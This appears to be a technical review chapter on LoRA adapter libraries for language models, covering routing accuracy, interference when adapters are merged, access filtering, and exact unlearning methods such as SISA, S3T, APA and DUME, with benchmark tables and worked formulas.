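Back and colleagues then tried the routers that work from weights. This time they split long texts into chunks and trained one adapter per chunk. On QuALITY, the multiple-choice test about long articles, Llama-3.1-8B scored as follows when each router chose one adapter:

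| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 32.0% |
| Arrow | 33.7% |
| SpectR | 35.6% |
| LAG | 36.3% |
| Embedding match | 37.8% |
| Single adapter, undivided text | 42.4% |

Arrow did better than the other routers on NarrativeQA, a test about longer stories, but it also scored below the single adapter. Part of the loss comes from questions that draw on several chunks, for which no single choice could be right. Merging the top three candidates helped on QuALITY, where the embedding router then matched the single adapter.

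An operator who needs to delete topics can't use a single adapter, so the comparison shows what the operator gives up to be able to delete them. Part of that loss is avoidable when the question's topic is already clear from context, for example because a hospital employee is working in the billing system or has opened a particular patient's file.

### The wrong adapter

A user who gets the wrong adapter usually can't tell. AdapterSwap, Arrow, SpectR, LAG and JevSoup all rank the adapters and take the best, even if no adapter fits the question. Suppose the hospital has retrained its finance adapter on a new price list, and the router sends a question about prices to the cardiology adapter. The model may then state a price that the base model learned years ago, as confidently as it would the correct one, even though the finance adapter was updated successfully.

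A badly chosen adapter can also be worse than none. In the LAG experiment, the base model answered 50.8 per cent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The right adapters left accuracy unchanged, but it fell to 44.2 per cent with the adapters Arrow chose and to 46.5 per cent with those LAG chose. Routers could reduce this harm by using the base model when every adapter's score is low.

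AdapterSwap applies its access rules before the router chooses an adapter, so even a router that is wrong a quarter of the time can't choose a forbidden one. If the system instead relied on the router to detect forbidden questions, each mistake could let one through.

The access filter has a different weakness. Once the filter excludes the best adapter, the router looks for a substitute, and a good router is likely to find one. When Dhasade and colleagues removed the adapter trained for each task, along with its sample questions, their router still reached 88.4 per cent of that adapter's score. In the same situation, LoRAWeaver's average fell only from 50.2 to 47.7. Some of the remaining ability comes from the base model, but these routers are designed to draw on related adapters.

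Specific text is harder to replace. In Fleshman and colleagues' test with barred websites, perplexity rose sharply for all four base models, and most for Gemma, from 3.1 to 68.0. That result depends on the barred material being in one cluster. If an operator blocks an adapter on dangerous viruses but has filed some of the same laboratory methods under vaccine production, the router is likely to send questions about those methods to the vaccine adapter.

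## What does interference between adapters look like?

Merging adapters often destroys the knowledge a question needs, even when the right adapter is among those merged. Merging is the obvious response when a router can't reliably choose one adapter or a question needs more than one. In AdapterSwap, for example, merging the router's top three adapters would nearly always include the right one.

### Two adapters, one input

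The mechanism is easy to follow in rank-1 adapters, the smallest possible. In these, B is a single column u and A is a single row vᵀ, so the update is uvᵀ. For an input x, the adapter adds u(v · x) to the layer's output. The vector v determines how strongly the adapter responds to x, and u sets the direction of the change.

Suppose x comes from a text on topic 1, with v₁ · x = 1 and v₂ · x = 0.6. The second adapter holds nothing about topic 1 but still responds, because texts on different topics have much of their language in common. The two simplest ways to merge give

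sum: (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ)x = u₁ + 0.6u₂

average: ½(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ)x = 0.5u₁ + 0.3u₂

Summing keeps the right update at full strength and adds the wrong one at 0.6 strength. Averaging halves both, so the wrong update is still 60 per cent as large as the right one, and the right one may now be too weak to change the model's answer.

Interference gets worse as more adapters are merged. If the system averages N adapters, the right one contributes only 1/N of its update. Suppose each of the others produces an update c times as large as the right one, in an unrelated direction. Their sum is then c√(N − 1) times as large as the right update. For c = 0.6, that ratio is 0.6 with two adapters, 0.85 with three and 1.2 with five. In a real network this happens at every layer, so later layers also receive inputs that earlier ones have distorted.

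Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, derive the same unwanted term for adapters of any rank:

(W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)x = (W₀ + B₁A₁)x + B₂A₂x

The first part is the output with the right adapter alone, and B₂A₂x is the interference.

### Averaging A and B separately

An adapter is stored as two matrices, and it is tempting to average all the A matrices, average all the B matrices, and multiply the results. For two adapters this gives

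½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two products are cross terms. They pair one adapter's input directions with another's output directions, a combination that no training run produced. In the rank-1 example, the output is 0.4u₁ + 0.4u₂. An input on topic 2 with the matching overlaps would give the same output, so the merged adapter can no longer distinguish the topics. At higher ranks, it loses less of this ability.

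Cross terms may explain why the starting weights matter. Fleshman and colleagues started all their adapters from the same random seed and report that this is critical for mixing, as Chronopoulou had found for AdapterSoup. If training leaves A₁ and A₂ close to their starting point, then B₁A₂ is almost B₁A₁ and B₂A₁ is almost B₂A₂, and the formula above reduces to the ordinary average. The disadvantage is that two adapters with similar A matrices also respond to mostly the same inputs.

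AdapterSoup averages the matrices separately by taking the mean of each parameter, though its adapters are small extra layers rather than LoRA. The AdapterSwap paper says that its system averages the top adapters but doesn't specify whether it averages their matrices separately.

Separate averaging can also get the scale wrong. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter on each of 150 Wikipedia articles and at first multiplied both matrices by 1/N before merging. This scaled each adapter's update by 1/N² instead of 1/N. Scores fell smoothly as they merged more adapters, and they attributed the decline to merging itself until they found the error. Multiplying each matrix by 1/√N fixes the scale, and PEFT, a widely used adapter library, does this in the version they used. With the scale corrected, cross terms made little difference. Over 56 groups of articles,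 including them raised the fraction of facts recalled by 0.009, well within the margin of error. Pulici and colleagues note that cross terms lowered scores by about ten points in an earlier experiment on eight image tasks.

### AdapterSwap's mixed adapters

The table gives perplexities from AdapterSwap's test on 21 websites, where only one adapter was trained on each page. The last column gives the perplexity when the system excluded the right adapter and used the router's top choice from the rest.

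| Base model | One adapter | Two averaged | Three averaged | Right adapter excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 588 | 1,456 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2 | 2.4 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 15.2 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 34.8 | 43.0 | 28.2 |

In tests by Fleshman and colleagues, averaging two adapters hurt Llama-2, Mistral and Gemma more than excluding the right adapter did, even though the right one was among the two at least 82 per cent of the time. Only Falcon did slightly better with the mixture. The researchers still call the results of mixing reasonable for every model except Gemma. They also tried averaging all the adapters a user may access, either equally or weighted by the router's scores, but left out the results because they were poor.

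Dilution alone can't easily explain Gemma's figures. Weakening an adapter brings the model closer to its base version, and a working base model doesn't have a perplexity of 1,456 on ordinary web text. Merging must have damaged the model's general ability to predict text. Cross terms or a wrong scale could have contributed, but we can't tell from the published description.

AdapterSoup used the same 21 websites and found the opposite, that averaging adapters worked better than using one. It tested on ten other websites that no adapter had seen, so averaging had no specific knowledge to dilute. GPT-2's mean perplexity was 27.6 without adapters, 24.0 with the one adapter that a clustering method chose, and 23.1 when up to five adapters were averaged. On pages from Yelp, the single adapter raised perplexity from 36.2 to 44.3, while the average lowered it to 34.8. Averaging all 21 adapters was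 worse than averaging up to five, with a mean perplexity of 24.3, probably because many were unrelated to the page.

Adapters can interfere even when trained on the same material. In a second AdapterSoup experiment, Chronopoulou trained several adapters on Booking.com from the same starting weights and averaged them three at a time. With a learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each training step) of 0.0005, the average had a perplexity of 10.0. With a rate of 0.007, the perplexity was 27.7, not much better than the 29.7 of GPT-2 with no adapter. The high-rate adapters may have been poor individually, but the result also fits Chronopoulou's suggestion that large steps move adapters further from their common starting point.

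### Better ways to merge

Back and colleagues compared merging methods on PaperQA, their set of questions about 15 machine-learning papers. An embedding model picked three adapters for each question, and the system merged them.

Plain concatenation, which joins the three adapters' A matrices and B matrices into one adapter of three times the rank, did worst. Its update is the sum B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃, which changed the base model too much. Scaling each matrix by 1/√3 turned the sum into an average and restored most of the lost quality.

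The best method was TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", which tries to stop updates from cancelling each other:

1. Trim: in each adapter, set the weights that training changed least to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each position, add up the positive values and the negative values across adapters, and keep the sign with the larger total.
3. Merge: average only the values that have the chosen sign.

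Suppose four adapters have the values 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and 0.02 at one position. Their plain average is 0.055, so almost nothing remains of the large value. TIES trims the 0.02 and keeps the 0.9 because it is larger than the combined magnitude of the negative values, 0.7. This reduces cancellation by discarding the second and third adapters' contributions at this position.

DARE, another method, sets a randomly chosen fraction p of the weights to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, which preserves the expected size of the update. It did worse than TIES and plain averaging. Back and colleagues suggest that random deletion removes weights that a particular fact depends on.

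TIES did only slightly better than averaging, and part of that difference may be due to scale. The formula Back and colleagues print for averaging multiplies both matrices by 1/N, the same error that misled Pulici and colleagues. If Back and colleagues' program followed this formula, each of the three adapters was added at one ninth of its strength. In *Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026), more advanced merging methods did not significantly improve on averaging. In Zhang and Zhou's experiments on eight language-understanding tasks, TIES scored 61.3 on average with one of the models, compared with 70.0 for a simple scaled sum.

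### How facts disappear in a merger

To test the effect of merging separately from that of routing, Back and colleagues took questions from N papers and merged exactly the N adapters trained on those papers, so the merge included all the necessary knowledge and no irrelevant adapters. Answer quality was highest with one adapter and fell steadily as N rose to five, even though they used TIES, a merging method designed to reduce interference.

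Rakotonirina and colleagues found a steeper fall with Qwen3-8B. They trained a rank-64 adapter on each document, then retrieved the documents most relevant to a question and averaged their adapters. FinQA questions require calculations from companies' earnings reports, and TechQA questions are about technical support.

| Test | No adapter | One adapter | Three averaged | One adapter for all documents |
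|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 2.9 | 34.5 | 4.9 | 13.0 |
| TechQA | 21.1 | 57.4 | 23.5 | 40.0 |

Merging three adapters removed nearly everything they had added. On QuALITY, the multiple-choice test about long articles, scores fell more slowly, from 70.8 with one adapter to 44.2 with ten, close to the 43.6 the model scored with none. With ten merged, scores were about the same regardless of the adapters' size.

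Pulici and colleagues explain why merging looks almost harmless in other experiments. They gave each adapter an open-book test, in which the model answered questions with the article in its prompt, and a recall test, in which it filled a blank in a sentence without seeing the article. An adapter trained on a different article achieved 82 per cent of the improvement from the article's own adapter in the open-book test, but 2 per cent in the recall test, which is indistinguishable from zero. All the adapters had learned to extract answers from a text, but only the article's own adapter had learned the article's contents.

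Merging 16 or more adapters kept 87 to 89 per cent of the open-book improvement but only 12 to 16 per cent of the improvement in recall. The recall figures are imprecise because each article had only three factual test items, and the base model already recalled many of the facts. A single adapter trained on all the articles in a group kept 94 per cent, so the facts could fit into one adapter of the same rank.

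A simple model accounts for this pattern. Suppose each update consists of a part G that all the adapters share and a part Sᵢ specific to one document:

ΔWᵢ = G + Sᵢ

(1/N) Σ ΔWᵢ = G + (1/N) Σ Sᵢ

Averaging leaves the shared part, G, intact and reduces each document's own part to 1/N of its size, or about 6 per cent for 16 documents. This may also be why the averaged task adapters of Ostapenko and colleagues performed well, because much of what they had learned probably belongs to G. A library of facts, however, depends on each document's own part, which averaging shrinks.

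### Do orthogonal adapters combine better?

Many proposed remedies are designed to make adapters orthogonal, meaning the cosine similarity of their updates is zero. The evidence that this helps is mixed.

*Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that the accuracy of merged adapters on image tasks drops significantly as the adapters become less orthogonal. Cao, Truong and Lizarraga (2025), in *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation*, found a similar trend for text. They trained adapters for mathematics, medicine and finance on the smallest GPT-2 and added them in pairs. The least similar pair had 9 per cent lower perplexity than one adapter trained on both subjects, while the most similar pair had 28 per cent higher perplexity. Adding all three adapters raised perplexity by 50 per cent. The trend is based on only three pairs on a very small model.

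Other experiments found no benefit. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, worked with image generators, where one adapter might hold a particular dog and another a particular toy. Their method lets each adapter write only to its own randomly chosen positions in a layer's output, so the adapters' contributions are always orthogonal. People preferred a plain sum of the adapters for 81 per cent of the images. Random selection itself lowers image quality, so the fairer comparison is with random selection that allows overlap. In that comparison, the orthogonal version won 53 per cent of the time, which is close to a tie. *PermDoRA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for language models. The average cosine similarity between its subject adapters was 0.147 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.097 on Mistral-7B, but a merging method based on the geometry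 of the updates improved neither model.

The article adapters of Pulici and colleagues are the clearest counterexample. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.0066, but merging them still lost most of the facts. Low similarity partly results from random starting weights. Pulici and colleagues calculate that two adapters trained with identical learning signals, but started from different random A matrices, would have a similarity of about 0.0018.

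The rank-1 example shows why this measure can mislead. If all the vectors have length one, the cosine similarity of the two updates is

cos = (u₁ · u₂)(v₁ · v₂)

If u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular, the updates count as orthogonal whatever v₁ and v₂ are. However, the second adapter still responds to topic 1 with strength 0.6. Interference depends on v₂ · x, so it depends on the texts people submit as well as on the weights. Even when the adapters for other topics output zero, averaging all N adapters divides the relevant adapter's update by N.

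Zhang and Zhou therefore look at the inputs. They run samples from the other tasks through the network and record what reaches each layer. They then start A₂ along the r directions in which these inputs vary least, which minimises

‖A₂H₁ᵀ‖, subject to A₂A₂ᵀ = I

where the rows of H₁ are the recorded inputs. The minimum is rarely zero, because real inputs vary in every direction. Keeping A₂ fixed during training harmed the adapter's own task, so they let it change. With RoBERTa-large, a model with a few hundred million parameters, this raised the average score of the scaled sum from 70.0 to 76.6. The separate adapters averaged 87.9, so more than half of the loss from merging remained.

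This remedy makes adapter 2 depend on texts from topic 1, so exact unlearning of topic 1 requires retraining adapter 2 as well. If the operator treats every adapter this way, one deletion affects the whole library. Public texts on similar subjects might serve as samples instead.

A system can also remove overlap between adapters after training, using only the weights, as JevSoup does with its second adapter. In Wang and colleagues' tests, which measured skills rather than recall of facts, this step raised average accuracy from 74.6 to 75.3 per cent.

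Keeping adapters separate also uses up capacity. *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) trains one adapter for the general task and one for each document. The soft version of its method penalises a document adapter for using the task adapter's input directions. The hard version forbids it, which leaves the document adapter with fewer directions. If every adapter in a library needed its own directions, a layer with 4,096 inputs would have room for only 64 adapters of rank 64.

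*Latent Merger* (2026) reports that adapters generated by a hypernetwork, such as the one Doc-to-LoRA uses to turn a document into an adapter, lie much closer together than adapters trained in the ordinary way. Its method therefore merges the hypernetwork's intermediate representations of the documents, rather than the adapters themselves, and generates one adapter from the result. That adapter has a fixed rank, so it can become too small as the number of documents grows.

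### Subtracting general knowledge

If adapters contain a large shared part, another option is to remove it before combining them. Bagherifard, Rajabi and colleagues (2025), in *GenKnowSub*, train an extra adapter on a small sample of Wikipedia and subtract it from every task adapter:

residual adapter = task adapter − general adapter

They argue that the general adapter mostly reactivates what the base model already knows, so the task adapters lose nothing important. The residual adapters should also differ more from one another, which should make routing easier. The Arrow router then picks and combines them for each token.

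They tested this on Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, using general adapters trained on English, French and German text. The table gives average accuracy in per cent when they subtracted the mean of the three adapters.

| Test language | Base model | Arrow | Arrow after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.4 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| German | 39.6 | 42.1 | 46.0 |
| French | 44.1 | 44.0 | 47.1 |

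With the older Phi-2, subtraction added about one point in English and slightly lowered the results in German and French. The choice of what to subtract also matters. Subtracting the average of all the task adapters instead reduced English accuracy to 62.3 per cent, below the base model, presumably because that average contained skills the tasks needed. Subtracting this average would also be a poor choice for deletion, because every adapter would then carry a trace of every other cluster.

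GenKnowSub improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, but its tests did not measure whether an adapter still recalls the facts it was trained on. Subtracting G from each adapter also doesn't prevent dilution, because averaging the adapters still weakens each Sᵢ.

### Questions that span several adapters

Choosing one adapter avoids interference but fails when the answer depends on two clusters. Back and colleagues studied this with NarrativeQA, whose question writers had read a summary of the whole story. They cut 40 stories of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens into chunks of 2,048 tokens and trained a rank-4 adapter on each chunk, then compared these with a rank-16 adapter trained on each complete story. The model answered without seeing the text. Scores measure word overlap with reference answers, and higher is better.

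| Arrangement | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 13.08 | 16.35 |
| One adapter for the whole story | 27.05 | 25.78 |
| Best-matching chunk adapter | 19.95 | 19.13 |
| Three chunk adapters, merged with TIES | 22.42 | 21.15 |

Merging three adapters recovered only part of the loss. Merging did better on QuALITY, where the evidence for an answer is more often in one place. With Qwen, three merged adapters scored 46.3 per cent, compared with 44.1 per cent for the single adapter.

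Suppose we learn in an early chapter that the captain's sister is called Mara, and in a later one that Mara sold the house. To answer "What did the captain's sister sell?", the model needs both facts. The router may select only the first chapter's adapter, because the later chapter mentions neither the captain nor a sister. If it selects both adapters, merging them weakens both facts. Also, neither adapter learned the connection, because no training text contained both facts. An adapter trained on the whole story might learn it.

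An application could ask for the facts one at a time, using the first adapter to find the sister's name and the second to find what Mara sold. Each adapter then works at full strength, but something has to split the question correctly.

Another way to avoid merging weights is to run the adapters separately and average their predictions. If the right adapter gives the correct year a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one gives it 0.01, the average is 0.455, which is probably still higher than the average for any other year. When Chronopoulou combined the predictions of three Booking.com adapters, perplexity was 9.2, compared with 10.0 for the best average of their weights. But the model has to run once per adapter, so three adapters take about three times the computation.

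Training can also prepare modules to be used together. Roland and colleagues found that modules trained together combine better than separate LoRA adapters. In an ordinary library, the operator can train an additional adapter on two clusters that users often ask about together, such as cardiology and finance in a hospital. But deleting data from either cluster then means retraining this adapter as well as the cluster's own. If the operator of a library with 21 clusters trained an adapter for each of the 210 possible pairs, removing one document would mean retraining 21 adapters instead of one.

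## What happens when a topic has to be removed?

Operators accept the drawbacks of routing and merging because a library makes removal simple. To remove a whole cluster, the operator deletes its adapter and refits the router. More often, a request covers only part of a cluster, such as one patient's record among thousands, and the operator has to train a new adapter on the cluster's remaining documents. The new adapter must start from the base model because the old one's weights depend on the deleted record.

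### Shards and slices

This procedure is older than LoRA. SISA, the method that Bourtoule and colleagues circulated in 2019, is short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated", and works as follows:

1. Sharding: divide the training data at random into S separate parts, called shards.
2. Isolation: train one model on each shard, and exchange nothing between the models.
3. Slicing: divide each shard into R slices. Train its model on slice 1 and save a copy, called a checkpoint. Continue on slices 1 and 2 together, save again, and so on until training includes every slice.
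4. Aggregation: give each new input to all S models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.

To remove an example, the operator finds its shard and slice, loads the last checkpoint saved before training on that slice, and continues training without the example. The other models stay as they are because they were not trained on it.

Sharding saves much more than slicing. With 20 shards, one deletion affects a twentieth of the data. Slicing saves less because each stage of training repeats all the earlier slices, which makes the last stages the longest, and almost every deletion requires repeating those. If a request is equally likely to fall in any slice, the expected share of the shard's training that the operator must repeat is

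2/3 + 1/(3R)

Even with a very large number of slices, the average saving is therefore at most a third.

The disadvantage of sharding is that each model learns from less data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards, each divided into 50 slices. SISA handled eight requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining on records of shopping habits, and 18 requests 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA reduced the work of handling 39 requests by a factor of only 1.36, and the correct label was among the system's top five guesses 19 percentage points less often.

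Most of that loss disappeared when the models started from a pretrained network. When Bourtoule and colleagues adapted a network trained on ImageNet to a smaller image collection split into ten shards, top-five accuracy fell by less than one point. An adapter library has the same advantage, since the base model has already learned the language and each adapter has to learn only its own cluster.

SISA consults all of its models, whereas a library usually picks one. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training a controller to decide how much weight each model should get. They rejected the idea because the controller improved accuracy only modestly and would need retraining whenever someone withdrew data it had learned from. A library of facts can't avoid this problem, because usually only one adapter contains the answer and the system has to find that adapter.

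Random shards are also a poor choice for removing topics, because they scatter a topic's texts over every shard and every model then has to be retrained. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts SISA to delete whole classes of examples, and divides the data into structured subsets to limit the retraining. Clustering texts by subject or ownership limits retraining in the same way for a library of adapters.

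### What a batch of requests costs

The earlier formula for one patient's scattered documents also covers a batch of unrelated requests. If k requests fall at random on m adapters of equal size, the expected number to retrain is

m(1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ)

because (1 − 1/m)ᵏ is the probability that all k requests miss a given adapter. With 21 adapters and 20 requests, that is about 13. If all 20 requests concern one topic, and the topic is in one cluster, the operator has to retrain only one adapter, or can simply delete it.

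The table shows how the amount of retraining grows for a small and a large library that cover the same data. Each percentage is the share of the data that the operator must retrain on.

| Random requests | 21 adapters | 210 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 adapter (5%) | 1 adapter (0.5%) |
| 20 | 13 adapters (62%) | 19 adapters (9%) |
| 60 | 20 adapters (95%) | 52 adapters (25%) |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three requests per shard. By the formula, about 95 per cent of the shards need retraining at that point, which explains the finding.

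The library's advantage also depends on how long the operator can wait. With the library, handling 20 requests one at a time takes 20 retraining runs, while handling them together takes about 13. Waiting helps even more with a single large adapter trained on all the data, which would need 20 full retraining runs for separate requests but only one for a batch of 20. The library therefore needs 21 times less retraining when the operator handles requests one at a time, but only 1.6 times less when the operator handles them together.

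Deletion requests may be rare in practice. Bourtoule and colleagues estimate about one per million data points, based on Google's figures on the right to be forgotten. Requests are also unlikely to be evenly spread. In one simulation, a company operated in three countries, and users in one were five to ten times as likely to request deletion as users in the others. That country supplied a tenth of the data and about half of the expected requests. Grouping data by the likelihood of deletion reduced retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7 to 94.4 per cent. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that grouping could also make a system less fair, because people whom the system treats badly may be more likely to withdraw their data, and grouping would concentrate that data in a few shards.

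### AdapterSwap's deletion test

Fleshman and colleagues tested removal on their 21 website adapters. They took pages out of a cluster, retrained its adapter on the remaining pages and measured perplexity on the removed pages. For comparison, the last column of the table repeats their access test results, where the router had to choose another site's adapter.

| Base model | Before removal | After removal and retraining | Right adapter blocked |
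|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 2.9 | 13.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma | 1.7 | 25.8 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 15.2 |
| Mistral | 1.4 | 15.4 | 28.2 |

Perplexity rose sharply for every model. It stayed lower than in the access test, probably because the retrained adapter had still learned from thousands of other pages on the same site. The size of the increase suggests that the original adapters had memorised much of the text after ten passes over their pages, and that this helped them far more than learning what the pages of a site have in common.

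Neither test includes the perplexity of the base model without any adapter. This makes the access test hard to interpret, because a high perplexity could mean either that the model lacks the blocked knowledge or that the substitute adapter makes its predictions worse. Gemma's 68.0 looks like the second case. The omission matters less for the deletion test, since an adapter trained without a page is the right standard for what the system should know about that page.

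Fleshman and colleagues report that retraining one adapter is up to 80 times more efficient than training on the whole dataset. Their clusters range from a hundredth to a twelfth of all the pages. If training time is proportional to the number of pages, and every page is equally likely to be the subject of a request, the expected training time falls by a factor of about 18. This is less than 21, the number of adapters, because larger clusters receive more requests.

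The compute needed for a deletion depends much more on how much text is left in the cluster than on the size of the adapter. Adapter size hardly matters because every training step runs text through the entire base model. For Llama-2-7B, the adapter has about 160 million weights, or 2.4 per cent of the model, rather than the paper's figure of less than 0.1 per cent.

### Switching off layers

Retraining takes time. Until it is finished, the operator has to take the adapter out of service or keep using one that contains the deleted record. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, propose a method called S3T that makes a clean version available immediately. It applies SISA's slices to the layers of a LoRA adapter:

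1. Divide the shard into L slices.
2. Train the adapter weights in the model's last layer on slice 1, with the adapter switched off in all other layers.
3. Freeze those weights, and train the adapter weights in the second-last layer on slices 1 and 2.
4. Continue towards the first layer, adding one slice each time. A stage can also cover several layers.

The weights from stage i depend only on slices 1 to i. To remove a record in slice 3, the operator switches off the weights from stage 3 and every later stage. The weights from stages 1 and 2 can stay because their training ended before slice 3 was added. One stored adapter therefore replaces SISA's L checkpoints.

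But if the record is in slice 1, the operator has to switch off the whole adapter. S3T guards against this by training several copies of the adapter on the same slices in different orders. With four slices, the first copy might learn them in numerical order. Each further copy takes the previous copy's order and moves the last slice to the front, so the second copy starts with slice 4, the third with slice 3 and the fourth with slice 2.

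When a request affects slice 1, the fourth copy can still use slices 2, 3 and 4. If the next request affects slice 2, the third copy can still use slices 3 and 4. If it affects slice 3 instead, the best copy can use only one slice, even though slices 2 and 4 are both intact. Training all 24 possible orders would prevent this, but each order needs its own training run before the system goes into service.

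Some slices may be more likely to receive requests than others, for example because they contain data from younger users. These slices should come late in the order. If pⱼ is the probability that a request affects the slice in position j, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues score an order by

score = Σᵢ i · (1 − (p₁ + … + pᵢ))ᵗ

where t is the number of requests to plan for. The term in brackets, raised to the power t, is the probability that the first i slices all survive. Suppose three slices have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and t is 1. With the riskiest slice first, the score is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. With the safest first, it is 1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.9.

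The expected number of slices still working is the score's sum without the factor i, although the researchers describe the score itself that way. In the example, the expected number would be 0.6 for the first order and 1.4 for the second. The extra factor gives more credit to long unbroken runs of slices, so the score can still be used to rank orders. The researchers' algorithm chooses a set of orders by building them one position at a time, looking for high scores while never putting the same slice in the same position twice.

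Training layer by layer could have made the adapters worse, so the researchers compared S3T with ordinary fine-tuning on models from 86 million to 13 billion parameters. The smallest were image classifiers, and the largest were three Llama models, which the researchers trained to follow instructions. The table shows the Llama models' scores in per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects.

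| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | S3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 50.5 | 51.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.2 | 59.2 | 59.6 |

S3T matched ordinary fine-tuning here and on most of the other tests. But fine-tuning changed these scores by only a few points, so we can't tell from them whether S3T adapters would store a large body of new facts equally well. They might not, because S3T starts with the last layers, and Back and colleagues found that adapters in the later half of Llama filled up sooner.

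The deletion tests used image collections, with five shards of four slices each. Without retraining, SISA had no working model left after about 40 requests. S3T with four orders lasted longer and was almost as accurate as with all 24. Theory predicts a similar difference. A system with s shards, L slices per shard and B orders fails completely once requests have hit the first slice of every copy in every shard. If requests fall at random, the expected number of requests before that happens is roughly

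sL(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(sB))

SISA has only one order, so this gives 46 requests for SISA and 72 for S3T with four orders. Once there are as many orders as slices, adding more doesn't delay the failure further, because every slice already comes first in one of them. Over 1,000 requests on one of the image collections, SISA spent 2.8 times as long on deletions as S3T, and full retraining after every request took 25 times as long.

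Image classifiers can lose a slice of training data without much harm because the other slices contain similar pictures. In a library of facts, switching off the layers trained on a slice can also remove facts that nobody asked to delete. An operator could still use S3T as a stopgap by switching off the affected layers on the day of the request and retraining the adapter overnight.

### Removing one adapter from a merger

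Deletion is more complicated when the system merges adapters, but it stays manageable if the merge is temporary and the separate adapters remain on disk. *Exact and Efficient Unlearning for Large Language Model-based Recommendation* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this arrangement for a language model that recommends films or other items. The model reads the titles a user liked and disliked, then answers yes or no to whether the user would like a new title.

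Their method, Adapter Partition and Aggregation (APA), groups the training examples by content with k-means and limits the size of each group so that no adapter takes too long to retrain. It trains one LoRA adapter per group. For each new question, APA finds similar examples in a separate validation set, checks which adapters predict those examples best and gives those adapters more weight when it merges them all, so the model has to run only once per question. When a user withdraws data, the operator retrains the affected adapters, and the merging rule needs no training. Merging probably does less harm here than in a library of facts, because all the adapters learn the same kind of yes-or-no judgement.

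Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* that grouping data by content weakens APA's guarantee. As with the clustering method MBC, strict deletion requires repeating the grouping and, in the worst case, retraining every adapter. Grouping data randomly or by ownership avoids this.

A system can also merge its parts permanently. If the merger is a plain average of D parts, the operator can remove one of them with simple arithmetic:

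new mean = (D × old mean − removed part) / (D − 1)

For example, if three experts have the values 2, 4 and 9 for some weight, the mean is 5. Removing the third gives (3 × 5 − 9) / 2 = 3, which is the mean of 2 and 4.

*Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (Fanì and Ersoy, 2026) uses this calculation in a system called DUME, which combines several complete models, each fine-tuned on a different subject. DUME keeps their feed-forward layers separate, with a router to choose among them, and averages the other weights. To remove an expert, the operator deletes its feed-forward layers and takes its other weights out of the average. The paper's formula mistakenly puts the new mean on both sides of the equation. As written, its only solution is the removed expert itself, which would be 9 in the example.

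The router can also forget by subtraction. DUME calculates the router's weights directly as

W = (A + λI)⁻¹b

where λ is a small constant and I the identity matrix. A and b are sums over sample tokens: A records the network's internal activations, and b links them to the subject each token came from. The operator subtracts the removed subject's contribution from both sums and solves for W again, which requires no training run. But the activations for the other subjects come from a network with averaged layers. If the removed expert was part of that average when the operator recorded them, a strict deletion has to record them again. This problem doesn't arise in a version of DUME whose experts differ only in their feed-forward layers.

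Keeping the feed-forward layers separate also preserves the experts' abilities. With four models of three billion parameters, DUME reached an average of 96.8 per cent of each expert's score in its own field, compared with 76.3 per cent when all the weights were averaged.

Subtracting an adapter from a merger works only if each adapter contributes independently of the others. This isn't true of TIES, which chooses the sign of each weight by comparing all the adapters, so removing one can change what the others contribute. A developer who still has the separate adapters can merge the remaining ones again.

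### Deleting from a merger whose parts are gone

Kuo and colleagues consider an operator who has thousands of small datasets and doesn't want to store an adapter or model for each. The operator fine-tunes the base model on each dataset separately, adds the weight changes to a running total and discards the individual results. When someone asks for deletion, the operator fine-tunes the base model on that person's data again to reproduce exactly the same weight changes, then subtracts them from the total. This requires the operator to have kept the data and to train deterministically, with the same random seed, software and hardware as the first time.

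Training separately for each user takes more steps at first but fewer for each deletion. In the paper's experiments with 500 users, separate training took 20 steps per user, or 10,000 in total, while training one model on the pooled data took at most 800. A deletion then took 20 steps instead of up to 800. If each pooled training run takes the full 800 steps, separate training requires fewer steps overall after about 12 individual deletions.

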